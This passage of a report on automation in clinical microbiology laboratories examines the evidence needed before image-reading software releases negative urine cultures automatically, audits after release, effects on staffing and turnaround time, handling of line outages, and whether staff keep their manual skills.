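The poster's percentages imply about 1,350 negatives and 350 *E. coli* results. The yeast was the only mistake the review confirmed among the negatives. One error in 1,350 is a good result, but at that rate a laboratory releasing 100,000 such negatives a year would expect about 74 errors.

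The *E. coli* category looks riskier. One of those results was false, and another would have left out the enterococci. The poster does not list the omission as an error, but it could affect treatment because some common antibiotics for *E. coli*, such as cephalosporins, do not work against enterococci. Counting both gives two misleading reports in about 350, roughly eight times the error rate for negatives. The Edmonton study of BD's software also found that cultures labelled *E. coli* were often mixed.

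Releasing an *E. coli* result automatically would not finish the work on those plates either, because the doctor usually needs to know which antibiotics will work. For antibiotic testing, FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* still describes an operator choosing the colonies and carrying the plate to Copan's colony-picking robot.

The poster describes a comparison, not live automatic release, and it has the usual weakness of discrepant review.

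### Evidence before the first release

A laboratory can use the rule of three, applied earlier to dropped tubes, to work out how many positive plates it needs to test. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent positives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

The table assumes that 30% of urines are positive. The last column uses 300 urines a day, the highest daily number at the Melbourne laboratory in Brenton and colleagues' study.

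| Positives tested, none missed | Miss rate still possible (95% confidence) | Urines needed | Time at 300 urines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 3 to 4 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,300 | 11 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 33 days |

One miss in 300 positives raises the upper limit on the plausible miss rate to about 1.6%. To bring that limit back to 1%, the laboratory would need about 475 positives in total with no further misses.

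A laboratory also needs enough positives among the plates that are hard to read. At one PhenoMATRIX trial site, Site A in the FDA summary, the software missed growth on 4 of 2,440 plates (0.16%). All four were among the 592 plates with fewer than ten colonies, so the miss rate for those plates was 0.7%. The software missed none of the 1,848 plates with more growth. A laboratory could therefore collect thousands of positives with heavy growth and still learn little about the plates the software is most likely to miss. If light growth matters in some of its patients, it should apply the rule of three separately to plates with light growth.

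The reference reading needs as much care as the sample size. Aquino reports that when TriCore compared technologists' urine results with its written procedure, agreement ranged from 64% to 96%. The technologists had been asking extra questions, such as whether bacteria came from the specimen or had contaminated the plate. A laboratory should settle such questions before the trial, or it will be testing the software against several unwritten procedures. At least some readers should examine the physical plates instead of photographs.

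Li and colleagues recommend fixing the software version and its settings before the test, and counting independent plates instead of repeated images of the same plate. They also advise challenging the software with bubbles, scratches, fibres and condensation. For automatic release, the most useful trial is one in which the software assigns every result but technologists still read every plate before any result is released. The laboratory can then follow test results into the patient's record, which would also reveal errors unrelated to image reading.

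The laboratory also has to decide which negatives to exclude from automatic release. If it plans to have APAS Independence send negatives with a high white-cell count to a person, it has to test that connection too, which Brenton and colleagues did not do.

### Checks after release begins

Daily quality control will catch a broken system but not the typical missed positive. PhenoMATRIX has no quality control of its own. Laboratories check the WASPLab with a known strain of *E. coli* and a sterile broth, and all 441 checks at the three American trial sites passed. *E. coli* forms large, obvious colonies, so software could pass this check every day and still miss faint streptococci.

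An audit of released negatives is a more direct test. If a laboratory releases 200 negatives a day and a technologist examines a random 5% of them, the audit covers ten plates a day. In the earlier example of 1,000 urine cultures, about one in 200 negatives was a missed positive. At that rate, a technologist who overlooked none would find one about every 20 days. If serious misses are a tenth as common, the technologist would find one about every 200 days.

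The audit would detect a sudden failure faster. If a fault made one in 20 released negatives wrong, auditing about 60 plates would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Auditing that many plates would take six days, and the laboratory would release about 60 wrong results in that time. Examining more plates in the first weeks, and after any fault, would shorten the delay.

Random audits work better alongside targeted ones. Staff could examine every released negative from a urine with a high white-cell count, and recheck the earlier plate image when a patient's next specimen grows something. Missed growth is more likely on these plates, but they are not a random sample, so the laboratory cannot use them to estimate its overall error rate. The laboratory can also track the daily share of plates called negative, since an unexplained rise may mean that the software has stopped detecting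 some kind of growth.

Audits need physical plates as well as images. Under the cleared PhenoMATRIX workflow, plates stay in the WASPLab until a microbiologist has reviewed the images. Automatic release removes that review step, so the laboratory would have to set aside a sample of negative plates. Li and colleagues recommend that laboratories record the image, the software version, the software's confidence, any reviewer and the time. These records help a laboratory that discovers a fault find other patients it may have affected.

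### When something changes

A validation applies to one combination of software, agar, incubation time and plated volume. The Melbourne laboratory, for example, used horse blood agar and a chromogenic agar instead of the agars in the FDA's clearance of APAS Independence, and it tested software developed for the two agars it used.

| Change | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Different readings, or results that fail to reach the record | Rerun stored images with known answers, then follow test results to the record |
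| Brand or type of agar | Unfamiliar colours, background or defects | Plate the same specimens on both agars |
| Shorter incubation | Colonies too small or pale to detect | Photograph the same plates at the old and new times |
| Volume plated | Wrong counts, because each colony represents a different concentration | Plate new specimens and recalculate the thresholds |
| Laboratory's own rules | A correct reading sorted into the wrong category | Run stored cases with their patient data |

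Staff can check a software update fairly easily by running stored images of thousands of old plates through the new version. Testing a new agar requires new plates, so the stored images are of little use. Sampling should again favour light and slow growth, particularly if the laboratory shortens incubation to the 16 hours used in Halifax.

Dien Bard and colleagues describe FDA guidance from 2023 that lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future software changes along with its product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer may later make those changes, including retraining, without further approval. Dien Bard and colleagues say it remains uncertain who will make sure that a product still works between its clearance and later updates. A laboratory that uses automatic release therefore needs notice of each update and a way to return to human review until it has finished testing the update.

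### The case for and against automatic release

The main argument for automatic release is that technologists must look at many negatives to catch few errors. In the 1,000-culture example, with three missed positives among about 595 negatives, a technologist who overlooked 5% of the missed positives would look at about 210 negatives for each one caught, and one who overlooked half would look at about 400. If only one negative in 2,000 is a serious miss, catching one would require looking at about 2,100 to 4,000 negatives, or 70 to 130 batches of the size used at TriCore.

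Whether technologists should check each batch depends on how long the check takes and how much harm it prevents, and nobody seems to have measured both in one laboratory. A few seconds per batch would be well worth it to prevent a serious kidney infection, but at that speed technologists would probably catch fewer of the faint colonies. If they looked more slowly, they would catch more but use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

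Automatic release is also faster because negative results can go out at night without waiting for the day shift. But a laboratory can gain some of that speed by having staff read images remotely. Dien Bard and colleagues note that CLIA guidance allows remote review of digital images without a separate certificate for the remote site. One technologist at home could approve negatives for several hospitals overnight, although someone would still have to work that shift.

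The strongest objection to automatic release is that a single fault can affect many plates. A person's mistake usually affects one patient, whereas a bad update or a camera fault could produce false negatives all night. Someone approving batches of 30 might overlook one pale colony but would have a fair chance of noticing that a whole screen looked wrong. Without that check, the laboratory would rely on alarms and audits to detect the fault, with the delay calculated above.

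Automatic release also makes errors harder to reverse. Once a negative result is in the record, a doctor may stop antibiotics or send the patient home, and the laboratory may throw away the plate that would have revealed the mistake. A laboratory can limit this risk by releasing only some urine results automatically. For example, it could release "no growth" results from otherwise healthy outpatients with normal white-cell counts, and have a technologist look at the images from transplant recipients and patients with catheters.

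## What work does supervision take, and can staff keep the skills for it?

Automation seems to change what microbiology staff do more than how many of them a laboratory needs. Of five laboratories that published staffing figures from before and after installing a WASPLab, all processed more specimens per person afterwards, but only two had fewer staff. Staff spend less time spreading specimens on plates, but they still load the machine, read the images, process the specimens it cannot take and do everything by hand when it stops.

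### A shift beside the line

The University of Colorado Hospital's laboratory receives about 650 specimens a day and has used a BD Kiestra line since July 2022. UCHealth's *A lifesaver* (2023), an article from the hospital's operator, describes how staff divide the work. A technician loads tubes into the front of the machine. A supervisor works from a screen, with no plate on her desk. She opens a urine culture, adjusts the brightness, zooms in and marks the colonies that need testing. Another colleague examines a specimen that still needs manual work.

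NorthShore University HealthSystem, near Chicago, was the first American laboratory to install a full line, and it formally split these roles. Before that, a microbiologist might read hundreds of urine cultures in a day and do all the follow-up tests at the bench. Paxton (2017) reports in CAP Today that "readers" now read every kind of culture on a screen and note what further work each needs. Other staff load specimens, deal with positive blood cultures, prepare microscope slides and run rapid genetic tests.

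Automation also changes when work arrives. NorthShore's staff used to take about 300 urine cultures out of the incubator at once. When O'Reilly (2015) spoke to the laboratory's manager, Irene Dusich, a few months after the automated line went live, the line was photographing plates at 12 hours. Staff could read a urine culture plated at midnight by noon, instead of the next day. But images now become ready throughout the day, so somebody has to keep checking the queue.

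Alarms interrupt this routine. At NorthShore, some plate lids stuck, so the machine lifted the bottom of the plate along with the lid, causing errors and ruining plates. Dusich says new Teflon guides solved the problem completely by February 2015. Staff also need to compare the specimens received with the plates produced and the results due.

Some material never goes through the machine. Fontana and colleagues note that automated incubators usually cannot provide the low-oxygen or oxygen-free conditions that some bacteria need. Mukherjee and colleagues add that most automated lines leave people to pick colonies, run confirmatory tests and prepare Gram stains (dyed slides that give an early clue to the kind of bacteria). The Geneva team reports in *Evolving microbiology laboratories* (Cherkaoui, Renzi and colleagues, 2026) that it evaluated an automated reader for Gram stains but did not put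 it into routine use.

Routine cleaning seems to take little time. Alzahrani and colleagues, in Riyadh, say that staff typically clean the Kiestra line once a month, as BD recommends. After each batch, staff remove the racks, wipe the loading area and check that the machine is ready. These tasks took a median of 25 seconds for experienced technologists and 55 seconds for newer ones. Neither time was significantly shorter than cleaning up after manual plating.

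### Fewer people or more specimens?

Most of the staffing figures come from four North American laboratories studied in *Benefits Derived from Full Laboratory Automation in Microbiology* (Culbreath, Piwonka and colleagues, 2021). A Copan consultant carried out that study's workflow analysis. *Conversion of a classical microbiology laboratory to a total automation laboratory* (Trigueiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth laboratory, in Lisbon. Four of the paper's ten authors worked for bioMérieux, which supplied the laboratory's new mass spectrometer and the consultants who reorganised its work.

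The table gives peak-day volumes for the first four laboratories and the weekday average for Lisbon.

| Laboratory | Specimens a day, before and after | Full-time posts, before and after | Specimens per post, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis-Knighton, Louisiana | 222, 325 | 7.9, 6 | 28, 54 |
| TriCore, New Mexico | 872, 1,083 | 16, 16 | 55, 68 |
| Hamilton, Ontario | 957, 1,565 | 23, 24 | 42, 65 |
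| Sutter Health, California | 1,125, 1,648 | 30, 36.5 | 38, 45 |
| Joaquim Chaves, Lisbon | 492, 621 | 10, 8.5 | 49, 73 |

Culbreath and colleagues nevertheless report that all four of their laboratories saved posts, because they count hires that the laboratories avoided. They assume that staffing would otherwise have grown in proportion to the number of specimens. At Hamilton, that would have meant 37.6 posts instead of 24, a saving of 13.6 posts and almost $1.2 million a year. The assumption is generous, since a growing laboratory can often use its staff more efficiently without a robot, and eight years passed between the two measurements.

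The totals also don't show the shift from plating to reading. At TriCore, the number of people plating specimens fell from seven to four, while the number reading and working up cultures rose from nine to 12. Two of the extra posts were for antibiotic testing. Sutter Health had two plating robots before it installed the full line. Its plating staff stayed at 13, and its reading and testing staff grew from 17 to 23.5.

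Some of the staff savings came from moving plating to a central laboratory. Willis-Knighton had been plating about 70% of its specimens at three hospitals, using 0.3 of a post at each. Moving that work to the central laboratory saved 0.9 of the 1.9 posts. PCL Alverno, the Indiana laboratory, did the same on a larger scale. According to Paxton, its 26 hospitals could each give up about one post on average, while the central laboratory added only two. The robots made this practical, but a laboratory could also centralise manual plating.

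These figures probably leave out some supervision work. Culbreath and colleagues counted the hours spent processing specimens and working up cultures, and those hours may not include testing software updates, auditing released results or rewriting the sorting rules.

Timing studies suggest more modest savings for a hospital. By the Riyadh timings, automated loading saves about 21 seconds per urine specimen for an experienced technologist and 27 for a newer one. On a line the size of St. Paul's, which handles 280 specimens a day, that would save between an hour and a half and a little over two hours a day, or about a quarter of one person's shift. The saving would be larger if many specimens needed several plates.

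The time saved in reading is harder to determine. In San Diego, Chiu and colleagues found that sorting took 17 seconds per plate with APAS and 42 seconds by hand. But the machine reads about 200 plates an hour, or one every 18 seconds, so the APAS figure probably reflects the machine's speed more than staff time. The whole process, from urine to identified organism, was 52 minutes shorter with APAS, but this difference could have been due to chance.

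Laboratories have used the time they saved in different ways. NorthShore cut six posts by not replacing people who left. Lisbon moved some qualified staff to clinical work during the pandemic. In Geneva, Cherkaoui and colleagues say they used the gains to train a more versatile workforce, make schedules more flexible and support innovation. They give no staffing figures, so it is hard to judge how much time they had for this.

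Many laboratories are also short of staff. Chiu and colleagues cite an average vacancy rate of 7.2% across American laboratory departments, from a 2016–2017 survey. Trigueiro and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which up to 80% of microbiology laboratories had vacancies that they struggled to fill. The second figure is much higher, but it counts laboratories rather than posts. If 7.2% of posts were vacant at random, a laboratory with 20 posts would have a 78% chance of at least one vacancy. In 2026, Cherkaoui and colleagues still describe staff shortages as a reason for automating, but they don't give a rate.

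### How much of the speed comes from the machine?

Laboratories often change their working hours and routines when they automate, so faster results may not be due to the machines. The Lisbon study separates the effects of the machines from those of reorganisation better than most because the team measured results before automation, after the machines were running, and again after workshops on organising the work.

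For positive urine cultures, the median time to a final result fell from 73.7 hours to 47.4 with the new equipment, then to 40.0 after the workshops. For positive vaginal swabs, it fell from 70.3 hours to 62.2, then to 48.2. The equipment therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement for urine but just over a third for swabs.

The workshops led staff to read each type of specimen at set times, work from a list of priorities for each hour and hold two five-minute meetings a day. They read urines between 8 and 11 a.m. so that they could start identification and antibiotic testing early enough to release many results the same day. A manual laboratory could do much of this too. The study did not test the workshops without the machines, so their separate effect is unknown. The "equipment" stage also combined the WASPLab with a new mass spectrometer, and the laboratory moved to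 a new building.

Trigueiro and colleagues also report that productivity reached 110 specimens per post after the workshops. This theoretical figure is based on the 935 specimens a day that the team thought the same staff could handle, but the laboratory was still receiving about 621.

The median turnaround time for negative urines rose from 13 to 21.3 hours after automation. The laboratory had previously used an analyser to screen urine for particles and discarded many apparently negative specimens without culturing them. It stopped doing so to simplify the workflow.

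At Willis-Knighton, the average time for a urine result fell from 30.8 to 23.0 hours, while the laboratory went from reading cultures 11 hours a day to 24. Culbreath and colleagues attribute 5.7 of the 7.8 hours saved to automation and 2.1 to the longer schedule.

Culbreath and colleagues' estimate for TriCore is less convincing. The median time there fell from 35 to 21 hours, and the largest drop, of eight hours, came with the plate-sorting software. TriCore also extended its reading hours, which cut the share of urine cultures that became ready when no staff were scheduled to read them from 11% to 4%. They therefore credit 7% of the 14 hours saved, or about one hour, to the new schedule. But the 7% is a share of cultures, and a culture that became ready overnight would have waited at most six and a half hours for the morning staff. Avoiding that wait for 7% of cultures would reduce the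 average by less than half an hour. Neither calculation includes later steps, such as identification, which the longer schedule may also have sped up.

In Geneva, automation helped most with negative urines, for which the median time to result fell from 52.1 to 28.3 hours. Trigueiro and colleagues report only a trend towards faster results for positive urines, which they attribute to how the laboratory organised its work. A negative culture is finished once the plate has been read, but a positive one has to wait for Geneva's daytime testing.

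West China Hospital's laboratory adopted Kiestra automation and a three-shift schedule together, so nobody can separate their effects. *Total Laboratory Automation and Three Shifts Reduce Turnaround Time* reports that the laboratory had previously read its plates between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. According to Cherkaoui and colleagues' summary, the two changes made spinal fluid results 22.5 hours faster, but urine, sputum and blood culture results only two to three hours faster.

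### When the line stops

A technologist first has to find out which part has stopped. If only the plating robot has failed, the incubators and cameras may still work, so staff can plate specimens by hand and put the plates into the line. Geneva already does this with catheters and prostheses. If an incubator has failed, the robot may be able to keep plating while staff carry the plates to ordinary incubators. PCL Alverno was running one of its two WASPs this way in 2017 because the computer connection for its automated incubators was unfinished.

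If staff have to plate specimens by hand, a reasonable order depends on how urgent each one is and how easily the laboratory could replace it.

| Order | Specimens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spinal fluid, joint fluid, tissue from operations, positive blood cultures | The infection may be dangerous, and some specimens are impossible to replace |
| Second | Sputum and wound swabs | Harmless bacteria may overgrow the important ones during a delay |
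| Third | Urine in tubes with preservative | The preservative allows some delay, and a new specimen is usually easy to get |
| Last | Screening swabs | The patient may feel well, and a nurse can take another swab |

Staff may be able to manage the plating itself. At the speeds measured in Riyadh, one person could plate 280 urines in two to three hours. Hamilton's 1,565 would take about 12 to 15 hours of work, which several people could share during the day. A failure late in the evening, when St. Paul's loads its specimens from the Yukon, would be harder to handle.

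Technologists also have to remember that a hand-plated urine may need a different calculation. Fifty colonies mean 5,000 CFU/mL on a Kiestra plate but 50,000 CFU/mL on a plate streaked by hand with a 1-microlitre loop, so staff need to record which method they used.

Emptying a stopped incubator could take longer than plating. If the Toronto procedure described earlier took ten seconds a plate, staff would need almost two and a half hours to empty a full carousel of 850. They would also need spare ordinary incubators, which the laboratory may have removed when it bought the line. If the incubator is intact but has lost its connection, as in the ReadA recall, waiting may be better than unloading it.

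Once the line is running again, staff have to reconcile the manual work with the machine's records. They can start with the list of specimens received and check that each one has the right plates and either a result or a planned reading time. A specimen with no plate may still be in a rack. One with two sets of plates may have been plated by hand and then plated again by the restarted robot, which could produce two conflicting reports. Specimens that were inside the machine when it stopped need particular care because it may have finished only some of their plates.

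Staff should also check the results they typed in during the outage against the original notes. Trigueiro and colleagues point out that the old Lisbon workflow was prone to mistakes because people labelled some specimens and entered results by hand. An outage temporarily brings those risks back, and staff may no longer be used to manual work.

### Do people lose the manual skills?

Chiu and colleagues write that reliance on automation "can reduce staff competency for performing manual workflows when necessary." They did not test this, but cite a 2019 opinion article about laboratory automation in general. That article draws on psychological research into driving and other automated tasks and includes no measurements of laboratory workers' skills.

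The claim is plausible, and the Riyadh timings offer some indirect support. Technologists with less than two years' experience took about three and a half minutes longer than experienced colleagues to process 25 urines by hand, but only 45 seconds longer with Kiestra. If experience explains the gap, people who join an automated laboratory may never become as fast at manual plating. However, the study compared just two technologists in each group and did not measure loss of skill. Even the slowest manual batch took under 17 minutes, so a lack of practice might slow work during an outage without making it unmanageable.

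Staff also varied in how well they plated by hand before the robots arrived. "Some people are just good at [streaking], and some people are not," Dusich told O'Reilly. A decline in this skill would be harder to notice than a loss of speed, because merged colonies, which take extra work to regrow, show up only the next day.

How much practice staff still get at processing specimens by hand depends on the laboratory. The St. Paul's line takes up to 70% of specimens, which leaves at least 120 a day for staff. Sutter Health puts about 96% on its line. On a peak day, that leaves about 66 specimens for a laboratory with 36.5 posts, or fewer than two each if shared equally, though a few people may do nearly all of them.

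Rotating staff between tasks is the obvious way to preserve their skills. NorthShore trains its readers on every type of culture, which broadens their reading skills, but a reader who never loads or plates a specimen would still lose practice at the bench. Geneva's policy of training people for several roles should help more, although Cherkaoui and colleagues do not report whether it preserved manual skills. In Lisbon, the training programme encouraged staff to see that "skills are transformed and not lost", but the study did not test this.

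Competency tests could show whether staff are keeping their manual plating skills. The CLIA rules already require American laboratories to assess testing staff twice in their first year and annually after that. A laboratory could add a timed batch of 25 urines plated by hand to these assessments, then check the next day how many plates had well-separated colonies. At the Riyadh speeds, each test would take a technologist 11 to 15 minutes. Repeating it every few months would reveal any decline in skills and provide some of the practice needed to maintain them.

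Skill in reading plates may matter more than skill in making them. In the earlier example of 1,000 urine cultures, the software leaves technologists about 406 plates to read. A trainee who reads only those plates gets less practice at recognising no growth or trivial growth, and would be poorly prepared to take over if the software failed. Technologists in most automated laboratories still pick colonies and do confirmatory tests, so those skills are less likely to fade.

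Rare organisms were hard to learn even before automation. Liz Kassner, a supervisor in her 43rd year at the Colorado laboratory, told UCHealth that the new line lets her concentrate on teaching colleagues to identify unusual bacteria that a community hospital would seldom see. Automated lines make it easier to build a teaching set, because a laboratory can save the photographs of a rare organism with its confirmed identity. Trainees would still need some real plates to practise picking colonies.

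### What staff think of the machines

Burckhardt (2018), in *Laboratory Automation in Clinical Microbiology*, calls the switch to automation "a strenuous process for the laboratory personnel". At NorthShore, Dusich saw some staff adapt at once and others after a few months, but some were still getting used to the line more than two years after it started. The most common complaint came from microbiologists who felt they were not doing their jobs if they only read images.

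Fear of losing those jobs is also common. Michael Scheu, a lead scientist at the Colorado laboratory, acknowledged it but said the hospital was opening another tower and the workload was not falling. Demand there had grown by about 10% a year for more than a decade. Staff in a laboratory with a stable workload would have less reason to feel reassured. This account also comes from an article published by the hospital, which is unlikely to feature its unhappiest employees.

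Adalbjörnsdottir's *Case study evaluating the use of collaborative robots*, an undated poster from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, gives a more mixed account. The hospital tested a two-armed robot that put antibiotic disks on culture plates, a task that staff otherwise repeated hundreds of times a day. All six employees interviewed were positive about working with it. They liked having more time for other tasks and a lower risk of strain injuries, and thought it looked cooler than the other equipment. But they worried that robots might eventually replace them, and wanted this one to work faster, since it was much slower than a person.

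Staff also asked for an alarm to make the robot easier to monitor. The robot photographed each plate to check that the disks were in place, but without an alarm, someone has to keep walking over to see whether it has stopped. This takes up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.
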